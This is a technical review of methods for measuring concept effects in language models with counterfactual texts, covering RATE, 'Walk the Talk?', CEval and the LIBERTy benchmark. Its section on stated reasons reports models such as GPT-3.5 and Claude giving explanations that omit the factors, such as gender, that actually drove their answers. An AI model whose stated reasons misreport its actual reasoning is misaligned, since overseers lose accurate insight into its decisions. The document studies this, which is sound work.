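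As Reber and colleagues added typos to more of the words in reviews that start with a vowel, the single-rewrite estimate and the difference in group averages both moved further below zero, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. They also estimated how length affects a sentiment classifier. They changed the mix of about 9,100 reviews in steps, from no correlation between length and sentiment to a set in which every positive review was long and every negative one short. The difference in group averages changed greatly, while RATE's estimate hardly moved. The single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly but stayed near zero, probably because a review usually keeps its sentiment when its length changes.

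In both tests the true effect is approximately zero, so they show that RATE does not report a spurious effect, but not that it correctly measures the size of a real one. In a third test, on helpfulness, the effect is real but its size is unknown. RATE's estimate stayed nearly constant as the correlation with complexity grew.

On widely used reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates than comparing group averages did for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and larger estimates for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that reward models' reported preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. One model, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, had improved less than it seemed and may have begun to penalise complexity.

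RATE can't remove a side effect that depends on the direction of the rewrite. If GPT-4o adds detail whenever it makes a response more helpful and cuts detail whenever it makes one less helpful, the two rewrites differ in length, and the estimate includes the effect of that difference.

Having only two values for the attribute causes another problem. One response in the published samples calls bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup but is labeled negative. GPT-4o changed the phrase to "a wonderful example" when asked for positive sentiment, and then to "a disappointing example" when asked for negative sentiment. The original and the two rewrites scored 0.100, 0.102 and 0.051. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of positive sentiment is therefore 0.002, while RATE's is 0.052. Most of the gap arises because the original was not negative, so the single rewrite compares two kinds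 of praise while RATE compares praise with criticism. Neither estimate is a corrected version of the other, because they measure different changes.

Rewriting twice also adds noise. Suppose $h$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$ across rewrites. For a single text, the expected squared error is $(h_{\text{original}}-\mu)^2 + s^2$ with one rewrite and $2s^2$ with two. The extra rewrite therefore reduces the expected error for a text full of typos but increases it for a text that GPT-4o would have left almost unchanged. The added noise is harmless in an average over thousands of texts, but it would worsen scores on a benchmark that scores each text separately, as CEBaB does.

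### Checking a model's stated reasons

Language models can also explain their answers in words. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) used rewritten questions to test whether such explanations are true. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time and cited skills and age. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and none of its explanations mentioned gender.

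For each concept, the method computes two numbers. The causal effect compares the model's answers to the original question $x$ with its answers to versions in which concept $C$ has another value $c'$, and averages over these values:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{c'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{C\to c'})\,\big\|\,P(Y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $m$ is the number of alternative values, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of answer probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. For the nursing question, the probabilities change from (0.26, 0.74) to (0.70, 0.30), which gives 0.42. The other number, the explanation-implied effect, is the share of explanations that give the concept as a reason, and for gender it is zero. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two numbers across that question's concepts.

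Matton and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify the concepts, write the altered questions and label which concepts each explanation cited. They collected 50 answers to each question. With so few answers, chance alone produces a divergence above zero, so they estimated the effects with a Bayesian hierarchical model. They assumed that concepts of the same category, such as social identity, tend to have effects of similar size throughout a dataset, although the direction can differ. They used a similar model to combine the correlations from different questions, because a correlation based on three or four concepts is unreliable.

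They tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. These are the faithfulness scores, with 90% credible intervals:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) |
| Medical exams | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

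GPT-3.5, the oldest model, has the highest score on both, but the intervals overlap too much to establish a ranking. Individual questions are more informative. One describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks who is generally incompetent. All three models nearly always answered "undetermined". When GPT-4o removed the information about wealth, both GPT models frequently chose the man who had asked for help. The information about wealth had therefore contributed to their refusal to choose, but their explanations mentioned only the ambiguity of the question. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training. They also found a hidden bias opposite to the usual stereotype. GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help when he was rich.

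In a medical question about a 19-year-old woman who refuses food, removing her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, at 0.32. Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental state, but nearly all of them mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.10 or less.

The bake-sale question also shows how much the statistical model affects the scores. For GPT-4o, the effects of the men's tasks, the activity and their wealth were 0.03, 0.03 and 0.64, and GPT-4o cited them in its explanations at rates of 1.00, 0.00 and 0.00. The ordinary correlation between these effects and rates is −0.50, but the reported score is −0.34 because the statistical model pulls each question's score towards the rest of the dataset. Claude's three effects were all 0.03 after rounding, so its score of 0.45 on this question depends mainly on tiny differences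 and on its results for other questions.

All these effects include GPT-4o's editing errors. If GPT-4o removed a patient's mental state and also made the case sound less urgent, the method would attribute the effect of both changes to mental state. Matton and colleagues judged the edits generally good but reported occasional errors, and cases where the method fails because two concepts are correlated.

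### Paraphrases as a control

A model's answer may depend on the particular wording of a counterfactual, even when the edit is flawless. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer in 14.9% of cases, while paraphrasing one sentence without changing its meaning changed it in 14.1%. The gender result alone is therefore not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

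One proposal is to compare every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the words, and test whether the targeted edit changes the output more. When this control was applied to an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. In the task of predicting people's occupations from their biographies, however, there was still clear evidence of gender bias after applying the control.

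This criticism applies most to measures without a sign. A change in wording can make an answer more likely in some questions and less likely in others. These changes cancel in a signed average, as in RATE, but accumulate in a flip rate or a divergence, so the result is above zero even if the concept has no effect. The causal effects in *Walk the Talk?* are divergences, and its hierarchical model accounts for random variation between answers to the same question, but not for sensitivity to the wording of the rewrite. This sensitivity probably can't explain effects as large as 0.32 or 0.64, but many of the published effects are below 0.05. A paraphrase of each question would show how large an effect has to be to exceed that of wording alone.

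A concept can have an effect even when changing it alters no more answers than a paraphrase does. Gender, for example, could shift the answers slightly but consistently in one direction. Yang and colleagues therefore also recommend a regression on signed changes, which can detect such an effect.

### Scoring the texts themselves

Most evaluations of generated counterfactuals score the texts without measuring the effect of any concept. *CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024) brought the usual measures together. Flip rate is the share of edits that change a classifier's prediction. Token distance counts the words that an edit inserts, deletes or replaces. Perplexity measures fluency by how well a language model, here GPT-2, predicts the text, with lower values for more predictable text. *CEval* also used ChatGPT to rate grammar, cohesiveness and fluency from 1 to 5.

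They compared four automatic methods with human edits of 488 film reviews. The human edits came from crowd workers (Kaushik and colleagues) and experts (Gardner and colleagues). Among the automatic methods, MICE finds the words that matter most to the classifier and replaces as few as it can to change the prediction. GBDA is an adversarial attack, designed to fool a classifier. CREST uses a separately trained model to choose which words to replace. Llama 2 follows a simple prompt with one example.

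| | Flip rate | Token distance | Perplexity | Text quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICE | 1.00 | 38.5 | 62.1 | 2.77 |
| GBDA | 0.97 | 46.1 | 84.1 | 2.30 |
| CREST | 0.71 | 70.5 | 44.7 | 2.27 |
| Llama 2 | 0.70 | 73.9 | 41.3 | 3.14 |
| Crowd workers | 0.85 | 25.0 | 52.4 | 2.93 |
| Experts | 0.81 | 29.3 | 56.2 | 2.96 |

People made the smallest edits but changed the prediction less often than MICE and GBDA, which have access to the classifier. The researchers take the unchanged predictions as a sign of the classifier's weaknesses. GPT-2 and ChatGPT both rated Llama 2's text above the human text, so a benchmark that used them to measure fluency would rank its human references below a language model's output. People may disagree with such ratings. In a small study for *CREST* (2023), human raters found manual edits more valid and more natural than those of MICE and CREST.

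Flip rate is an especially poor way to score edits meant to measure a concept's effect, because a perfect edit may leave the prediction unchanged. If a model's predictions don't depend on noise, a method that keeps editing until the prediction changes has to alter something else, such as the food. It would then score well on flip rate while wrongly reporting a large effect of noise.

Asking whether the text's true label has changed is safer, but it requires a judge. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 judge models with 90 people on edits by five language models. The most reliable judges had no extra training on the dataset and came from a different family than the model that wrote the edits. Even the best judge's estimate of the share of successful edits differed from people's by 22.78 percentage points on average. Judges with extra training classified unedited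 texts most accurately but often agreed poorly with people about edited ones, so accuracy on a standard test doesn't show that a judge is reliable.

The measures also conflict. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked language models for inputs that would change their own predictions. On income data, 97% of the answers changed the prediction when the models could change anything, but only 36% did when the models had to make the smallest possible change.

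Newer work mostly keeps these measures. *iFlip* (2026) combines flip rate, similarity to the original and GPT-2's perplexity. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) adds the share of an edit's changes that fall on words people marked as evidence for the label. This measure detects edits to irrelevant words, but not edits that change two relevant concepts at once.

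The checks by Rafiuddin and colleagues come closest to what a concept benchmark needs. An edit must change the opinion about one aspect, leave the opinions about all others unchanged, and pass tests for meaning, size, fluency and contradictions. But a classifier judges the opinions, and it could share a weakness with the model under test. If both classify "drains quickly" as praise for a battery, the check would reject a correct edit that would have revealed the model's mistake.

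### Whether good texts give accurate effects

The available evidence suggests that good scores on these measures don't guarantee accurate effect estimates. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) compares edits of film reviews by GPT-4o and by experts. The two sets of edits have almost the same edit distance (0.133 for GPT-4o and 0.136 for the experts) and similarity to the original (0.953 and 0.939). But a classifier labelled 95.4% of GPT-4o's edits correctly and only 84.8% of the experts' edits. It labelled both the original and the edit correctly in 93.2% of GPT-4o's pairs and 81.6% of the experts', and its prediction changed in each of these pairs. The measured effect of sentiment on this classifier would therefore probably be larger with GPT-4o's edits than with the experts', and the distance and similarity scores wouldn't explain the difference.

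The typo experiment is an even clearer case. A rewrite that corrects the typos has the requested first letter and reads better than the original, so it would score well on both validity and fluency, yet it causes the two-point error. Token distance would flag the many corrected words in that review, but edit size isn't a reliable warning in general, because the paraphrases Yang and colleagues used also changed one answer in seven.

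Closeness can predict accuracy if the measure of closeness reflects the concepts. On CEBaB, Gat and colleagues measured similarity with their trained encoder and found that a retrieved review's error rose steadily as its similarity to the original fell.

A more direct check compares the explained model's outputs instead of the texts. Reber and colleagues rewrote responses to reverse their sentiment, reversed it again, and compared the reward model's scores for the results with its scores for the originals. The two distributions of scores clearly differed, which means the rewrites had changed more than sentiment. The check can reveal side effects that nobody thought to label, including those that change one model's outputs but not another's. It misses any change that the second rewrite undoes, such as detail that GPT-4o adds and removes along with praise.

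## 2026: counterfactuals derived from a known causal model

In CEBaB, diners wrote the original reviews about real meals, and workers wrote the edited versions about experiences they imagined. Toker and colleagues object that comparing texts produced in such different ways only approximates a concept's effect. The same objection applies to rewrites by a language model. In 2023, Gat and colleagues had already acknowledged that nobody can obtain true counterfactuals without knowing the complete data-generating process, and that knowing it is impractical for real text.

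LIBERTy uses texts with a known data-generating process. The researchers wrote equations that link the concepts and had GPT-4o turn the resulting values into text. To get a structural counterfactual, they change one concept, keep every random input the same, rerun the equations and have GPT-4o write a new text. Two of the four authors, Nitay Calderon and Roi Reichart, had also worked on Gat and colleagues' paper, so the reversal they report counts against their own earlier conclusion.

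### One job applicant, step by step

One of LIBERTy's three datasets consists of personal statements by job applicants. Every concept has numbered values. Women count as 0 and men as 1. Black applicants count as 0, Hispanic applicants as 1, white applicants as 2 and Asian applicants as 3. The three age groups run from 0 to 2, education from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate), and the applicant's quality from 0 ("not recommended") to 2 ("recommended"). The computer draws gender, race and age at random and calculates the rest:

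$$\begin{aligned}
\text{education} &= \mathrm{round}\big(0.4\,(\text{race}+\text{age}+\text{gender})+\varepsilon_E\big)\\
\text{experience} &= \mathrm{round}\big(0.5\,\text{age}+0.3\,\text{education}+\varepsilon_W\big)\\
\text{status} &= \mathrm{round}\big(0.45\,\text{education}+0.25\,\text{age}+\varepsilon_S\big)\\
\text{volunteering} &= \mathrm{round}\big(0.2\,\text{education}+0.3\,\text{status}+\varepsilon_V\big)\\
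\text{certificates} &= \mathrm{round}\big(0.15\,(\text{education}+\text{experience})+\varepsilon_C\big)\\
\text{quality} &= \mathrm{round}\big(0.3\,(\text{education}+\text{volunteering}+\text{certificates}+\text{experience})+\varepsilon_Q\big)
\end{aligned}$$

"Status" is socioeconomic status. Each $\varepsilon$ is random noise drawn from a bell curve. Any result outside the allowed range is set to the nearest allowed value.

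The paper's sample applicant is a 41-year-old Black woman in digital marketing with a high school education, nine years of experience and low socioeconomic status. Her record lists no volunteering or certificates. The paper doesn't give her noise values, so the table uses invented ones that fit her record:

| | Noise | Original | Status set to medium | Gender set to male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.05 | High school | High school | Bachelor's |
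| Experience | 0.10 | 6–10 years | 6–10 years | 6–10 years |
| Status | 0.10 | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Volunteering | −0.35 | No | No | No |
| Certificates | 0.10 | No | No | No |
| Quality | 0.10 | Not recommended | Not recommended | Potential hire |

Her race and gender count as 0 and her age group as 1, so her education is 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45, which rounds down to high school. For a man with the same noise, it is 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85, which rounds up to a bachelor's degree. The degree raises his status and quality. Gender affects quality only through mediators like these, and CEBaB's workers had to keep everything else constant, so they could not have produced this change.

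Raising her status changes nothing else, because status affects quality only through volunteering and she still doesn't volunteer. The paper illustrates this change with two complete texts.

GPT-4o writes the statement from the concept values, without seeing the equations or the quality label. It also receives a persona and a template, both written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The persona supplies personal details, such as her family's joke about her interrupting dinner to explain a new testing strategy. The template supplies an outline abstracted from a real personal statement. With 990 personas and 1,235 templates, one set of concept values can produce more than a million different statements. The counterfactual uses the same persona and template as the original, so the joke appears in both.

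A language model normally picks each word partly at random, and this randomness is an unrecorded input. Toker and colleagues therefore set GPT-4o to choose the most probable word every time. They also mention another solution, from Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2025). *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* treats a language model as a set of structural equations whose random numbers can stay fixed from one text to the next.

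Even with the randomness fixed, the two texts can still differ in more than the concept. In the original, the applicant writes "Despite coming from a low socioeconomic background, I have persevered". In the counterfactual, she says her medium background has given her a strong work ethic, but she also adds claims that she led teams and increased client engagement. A model that rewards leadership would score the counterfactual higher, and LIBERTy would record the difference as an effect of socioeconomic status.

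This is correct by the benchmark's own definition, because GPT-4o is part of the process and writes a different statement when the status changes. Toker and colleagues therefore call the measured effect exact. But the new claims may be chance differences in wording that an explanation method can't predict, just as it can't predict which wording a CEBaB worker will choose. The researchers call their references "silver" instead of "gold" because the process and the texts are synthetic.

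### The three datasets

The other two datasets are interviews with nurses and posts on a medical forum:

| | Nurse interviews | Medical posts | Personal statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label to predict | No, verbal or physical violence at work | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Quality of the applicant |
| Concepts besides the label | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Pairs for testing | 1,317 | 932 | 998 |
| Average length in words | 351 | 311 | 313 |
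| Concept values readers could find | 97.9% | 100% | 84.7% |
| Plausibility of the counterfactual, out of 5 | 4.63 | 4.62 | 4.07 |

Each test text has about three counterfactuals. Each dataset also has 1,500 texts for training and testing the explained models and 500 for the explanation methods, all without counterfactuals.

The nurse interviews follow a simplified causal graph from the Minnesota Nurses' Study, an epidemiological study of violence at work. In the published example, the researchers changed only the gender of James, a psychiatric nurse, from male to female. Under the model's equations, this also changed the nurse's department from psychiatry to intensive care.

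In the medical posts, the label is the patient's disease, which is a cause instead of an effect. It determines the symptoms, each of which can be absent, mild or strong. Light sensitivity and nasal congestion can also cause a headache, but the other five symptoms don't influence any other concept. Removing a patient's fever therefore leaves the disease and the other symptoms unchanged.

Thirteen graduates checked samples of the texts and gave average scores of 4.79 out of 5 for coherence and 4.85 for fluency. The personal statements are the weak point, because the graduates could neither find nor infer about 15% of the concept values, or more than one per statement. Toker and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o filters out socially sensitive details. If a statement leaves out the applicant's race, changing the race may change little in the text, and the measured effect will then be too small to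 show how the model treats race.

### Errors on individual texts

In a paper published in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen 2.5 on the synthetic texts, and gave Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o only instructions. The trained models were right 49% to 74% of the time, depending on the dataset.

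Most explanation methods retrieve texts from the 500 set aside for them. Approx, the lookup that Abraham and colleagues introduced as a baseline, requires the same values on all other concepts but allows one mismatch if necessary. ConVecs, a new method, compares predicted probabilities for the concepts instead of single labels. Fine-tuned matching uses the vectors of a DeBERTa model trained to predict the dataset's label, and sentence matching uses an ordinary text encoder. All four average the effects from three retrieved texts. Gemini 1.5 Pro writes the generated counterfactuals.

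The errors below are means of the three CEBaB distances, and order-faithfulness is the share of output entries for which a method ranks two concept changes correctly:

| | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| ConVecs | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Sentence matching | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (medical posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

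The paper doesn't report the error of a method that always predicts no effect, but one can estimate it from the size of the measured effects. Let $s$ be the sum of the absolute changes in the three class probabilities, which the paper does report. The changes add up to zero, so the length of the effect vector $y$ must satisfy

$$\frac{\sqrt6}{4}\,s \;\le\; \lVert y\rVert \;\le\; \frac{s}{\sqrt2}.$$

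If the cosine distance of a zero estimate counts as 1, the mean of its three distances is $(2\lVert y\rVert+1)/3$. These are the results for each explained model, averaged over the three datasets:

| Error | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen | Llama | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect (inferred) | 0.57–0.61 | 0.53–0.56 | 0.60–0.64 | 0.47–0.50 | 0.53–0.56 |
| Fine-tuned matching | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
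| ConVecs | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Approx | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Sentence matching | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Averaged over all five models, predicting no effect would score between 0.54 and 0.57, so the generated counterfactuals do no better. On GPT-4o, only fine-tuned matching is clearly better than predicting no effect. The strong results come mainly from the small trained models, but most people use models that are more like GPT-4o.

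LEACE, which erases a concept from a model's vectors in one step, needs a concept whose removal makes sense. The researchers therefore ran it only on the medical posts, where removing a symptom means that the patient doesn't have it, and only on the three trained models. Even there, LEACE has the highest error, 0.65, compared with 0.59 for generated counterfactuals, 0.46 for Approx and 0.29 for fine-tuned matching. The way the researchers applied LEACE may explain part of its error. According to the paper, they calculated the erasure from the last layer's vectors but applied it at the embedding layer, near the input. If the code does the same, it removes a direction that may be unrelated to the symptom at that layer.

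### Ranking whole concepts

Someone auditing a hiring model may only want to know which concepts matter most overall, so the researchers ranked the concepts by their average effects and counted how many pairs each method put in the right order. Averaged over the three datasets, fine-tuned matching ordered 84% of the pairs correctly, ConVecs 82%, Approx 77% and generated counterfactuals 62%. ConceptSHAP, tested only on the three trained models, ordered 41% correctly, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

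Generated counterfactuals did much better here on some datasets. For GPT-4o, they ranked 20 of the 21 pairs correctly on the nurse interviews, as many as fine-tuned matching, and 75% of the pairs correctly on the personal statements, compared with 64% for fine-tuned matching.

A correct overall ranking can still miss a concept an auditor cares about. The three concepts with the largest effects on GPT-4o's judgement of applicants were work experience, education and race. Fine-tuned matching replaced race with age in the top three, and generated counterfactuals replaced it with socioeconomic status.

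### How much GPT-4o and Llama respond to race, gender and age

The structural counterfactuals also show how strongly each model responds to a concept, whatever any explanation method estimates. The score is the average of $s$, so it can range from 0 to 2. The last column shows how much the same change affects the label in the equations:

| | GPT-4o | Llama | Qwen (trained) | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
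| Nurses: race | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Nurses: gender | 0.59 | 0.23 | 1.31 | 1.27 |
| Nurses: age | 0.30 | 0.23 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Nurses: department | 1.20 | 0.23 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| Nurses: years in nursing | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Applicants: race | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Applicants: gender | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Applicants: age | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Applicants: education | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 1.36 |
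| Applicants: certificates | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and Llama respond less to demographic concepts, probably because of safety training after the models' initial training. The scores give this explanation little support. GPT-4o responds about as weakly to certificates and years in nursing as to gender and age, and developers have no obvious reason to suppress those. It also responds more strongly to nurses' race than the equations specify. Neither model learned from the synthetic data, so there was no reason to expect either to reproduce the equations' effects.

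Llama's scores for the nurses lie between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts, probably because Llama mostly reacts to the wording, which changes whenever GPT-4o writes a new text. Yang and colleagues' paraphrase control would test this. If GPT-4o rewrote an interview without changing any concept and Llama's output still moved by about 0.22, the concepts would have almost no effect on the output.

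### Why generated counterfactuals lost

Generated counterfactuals had clearly beaten retrieval on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal on LIBERTy to the way people and language models edit. Both make small changes to the original, so a language model can closely match a CEBaB worker's edit, especially in a short review. Toker and colleagues write that a test against human edits is "not an assessment of causal effects" but of how well a model mimics human editing. Imitating an editor doesn't help on LIBERTy, because its reference counterfactuals follow the causal model's equations.

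That description of CEBaB is too strong. If an edit changes only what a review says about the waiter and the model's output changes, the edit caused that change, and its size is usually close to the direct effect of the concept.

The explanation for LIBERTy also raises a question of fairness, since Gemini never saw the equations. Its instructions for the personal statements named the concepts that had to stay fixed and those that might change, but not by how much. The sample applicant has a high school education only if her noise term is below 0.1, and changing her gender to male gives her a degree only if the term is above −0.3. Under the published noise distribution, between 50% and 69% of such applicants would gain a degree (50% if the paper's figure of 0.5 for the spread is a variance, 69% if it is a standard deviation). Her statement doesn't reveal the noise, so even an editor who knew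 the equations would often be wrong about her degree.

Matching has better information because its 500 texts come from the same equations and the same writer as the test texts. If men have more education in the equations, the retrieved statements by men will tend to show it. The researchers attribute matching's success to this. A company auditing its own hiring model would also have past applications from similar people, so the advantage isn't unfair in itself. The CEBaB matching methods also drew on restaurant reviews from the same collection. But the comparison does favour matching over any method that relies only on general knowledge.

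Two of the results don't fit the idea that knowledge of the equations decides the ranking. Approx requires the retrieved applicant to have the same education as the original, even when the change is to gender. It leaves out gender's effect through education, as a strict human editor would, yet its error is 0.45, lower than the 0.55 for the generated counterfactuals.

The medical posts are the other problem. For five of the seven symptoms, the equations change nothing except the symptom itself, so an ordinary edit should come close to the structural counterfactual. If ignorance of the equations were the main handicap, the generated counterfactuals should have done best here. Instead they did worst:

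| Error | Nurse interviews | Medical posts | Personal statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Sentence matching | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Approx | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Fine-tuned matching | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Without the medical posts, generated counterfactuals would do as well as sentence matching but still worse than Approx. For GPT-4o on the personal statements, they have the lowest error of all the methods, 0.43, compared with 0.50 for fine-tuned matching.

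Something else must have gone wrong with the medical posts, possibly the instructions. For personal statements, Gemini had to keep the causes of the changed concept fixed. The cause of a symptom is the disease, so the equivalent instruction would be to remove a migraine patient's light sensitivity while making sure the patient still has a migraine. Gemini might then have strengthened the other signs of migraine to compensate. This is a guess, because the paper prints only the instructions for personal statements.

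The failure is also concentrated in two of the five models, GPT-4o and Llama. On the medical posts, the order-faithfulness of generated counterfactuals is 0.31 for GPT-4o and 0.10 for Llama, but close to chance (0.46 to 0.48) for the three trained models. Scores this far below 0.50 probably result from reversed rankings or from ties counted as mistakes. For Llama, the ranking of whole concepts, which ignores the direction of the effects, was right for 52% of the pairs.

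A better prompt would have helped only a little. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on the personal statements and the three trained models, and chose the one that lists both the fixed and the changeable concepts. They write that it performed best, but it ranked third in their own results, with an error of 0.57 compared with 0.54 for the best prompt. Approx had an error of 0.40 on the same texts and models, so the choice of prompt doesn't explain the reversal.

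### The puzzle of the best matcher

Fine-tuned matching has an advantage when the explained model is DeBERTa, because the matcher is a DeBERTa model trained for the same task. Texts that are similar according to one model are probably similar according to the other, which would explain the low error of 0.16. Without DeBERTa, fine-tuned matching still has the lowest average error at 0.39, compared with 0.46 for ConVecs, 0.47 for Approx and 0.56 for generated counterfactuals. On Llama and GPT-4o alone, it leads with 0.44, but sentence matching is close behind with 0.48.

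It is harder to explain why the method works at all. When Gat and colleagues tried this kind of matching on CEBaB and retrieved one text, it did no better than random choice, probably because the encoder favoured reviews with the same rating. In LIBERTy it should find an applicant of the same quality and have the same problem. Yet on DeBERTa it ranks concept changes correctly 88% of the time, and a method whose estimates are mostly noise around zero could not do that.

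Toker and colleagues suggest that training on the task gives the encoder more meaningful neighbours, but that should have helped on CEBaB as well. Human editing doesn't explain the difference either, since both encoders only retrieve texts. The two tests differ in other ways, including the encoders and the use of three retrieved texts instead of one. Even with ten texts, though, the CEBaB encoder was hardly better than random choice. Until someone runs the same matcher on both benchmarks, recommending it for a third kind of text would be risky.

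### Does it matter that the texts are synthetic?

*Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers test causal machine learning, objects to synthetic data in general because it can contain only the features researchers know how to model. For example, the LIBERTy equations have no term for an applicant's accent, a gap in employment or a friend at the company. An explanation method that works well with eight known concepts may fail when an important one is missing.

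Toker and colleagues reply that readers found the texts fluent and the counterfactuals plausible. They add that language models write a growing share of real text, so many future inputs will resemble LIBERTy's. They also argue that an explanation only has to describe the model accurately, so the equations needn't describe real applicants. If a hiring model relies on an invented pattern, a good method should report that it does.

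The last reply is the strongest, and it answers the complaint that the equations misrepresent how race affects education. But it doesn't show that a ranking of methods on these texts will hold on others. How well matching works depends on how strongly the concepts correlate, how many there are and how many similar texts are available, all of which the researchers chose. Different methods come out best on CEBaB and LIBERTy, so at least one of the two rankings doesn't hold in general.

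To separate the possible causes of the reversal, human editors could change one concept in a sample of LIBERTy's texts. Every method could then be scored against both the human edits and the structural counterfactuals, using the same texts and explained model. If generated counterfactuals outperformed the other methods against the human edits but not against the structural counterfactuals, the type of reference would be responsible for the reversal. If they did worse than other methods against both, the cause would be the texts or Gemini's instructions. A second test could give Gemini the equations to show how much knowing them helps. The paper reports neither test.

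### Later work in 2026

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a reply to LIBERTy's argument or repeated the comparison on current models. GPT-4o, the strongest model explained in LIBERTy, dates from 2024.

The closest follow-up is *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), which uses LIBERTy's medical posts, among other texts, to study Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. It aims to draw a causal graph of the model's reasoning, with arrows from the concepts the model perceives to its prediction. The model under study proposes the concepts, labels the texts and writes chains of counterfactuals, where each counterfactual changes one concept in the text before it. The method rejects a rewrite if the intended concept didn't change or if more than one or two others did, and the model can try again up to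 five times.

On the medical posts, all three models proposed concepts that matched the symptoms in LIBERTy's equations, although they had not seen the equations. This is some evidence that GPT-4o wrote the symptoms into the texts clearly. The graphs are harder to check. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested whether the concepts with arrows to the prediction predicted it better than other sets of concepts did. For Gemini, these concepts gave the right prediction 67% of the time, compared with an average of 61% for the other sets. A concept can predict an output without causing it, so this test can't confirm the direction of the arrows.

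The method also relies on counterfactuals written by a language model, a kind of text that failed on the same posts in LIBERTy. That failure needn't carry over, because here the rewrites are supposed to reflect the model's own view of the symptoms. But structural counterfactuals already exist for these posts, and comparing the graphs' predictions with them would have been a stronger test. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues don't report this comparison, though they acknowledge that the model checks its own work and recommend outside validation.

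*Would this change your answer?* (2026) avoids the problem of unobservable counterfactuals by using a benchmark of narrower claims, each stating that a specific edit to a prompt changes how often a model behaves in a certain way. In one example, a model misstates the range of a function, and the claim is that renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" affects how often this happens. The researchers make the edit, run the model and count how often the behavior occurs. Because the claim is about the edit itself, they don't have to imagine what an author would have written.

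Each claim describes a change of at least 30 percentage points. It counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. This excludes borderline cases, but it also means the benchmark can't test whether an explanation detects a change of 20 or 30 points. A claim about a single change of wording, such as renaming two parameters, also provides little evidence about a concept like an applicant's gender, which can appear in a name, a pronoun or a career history.
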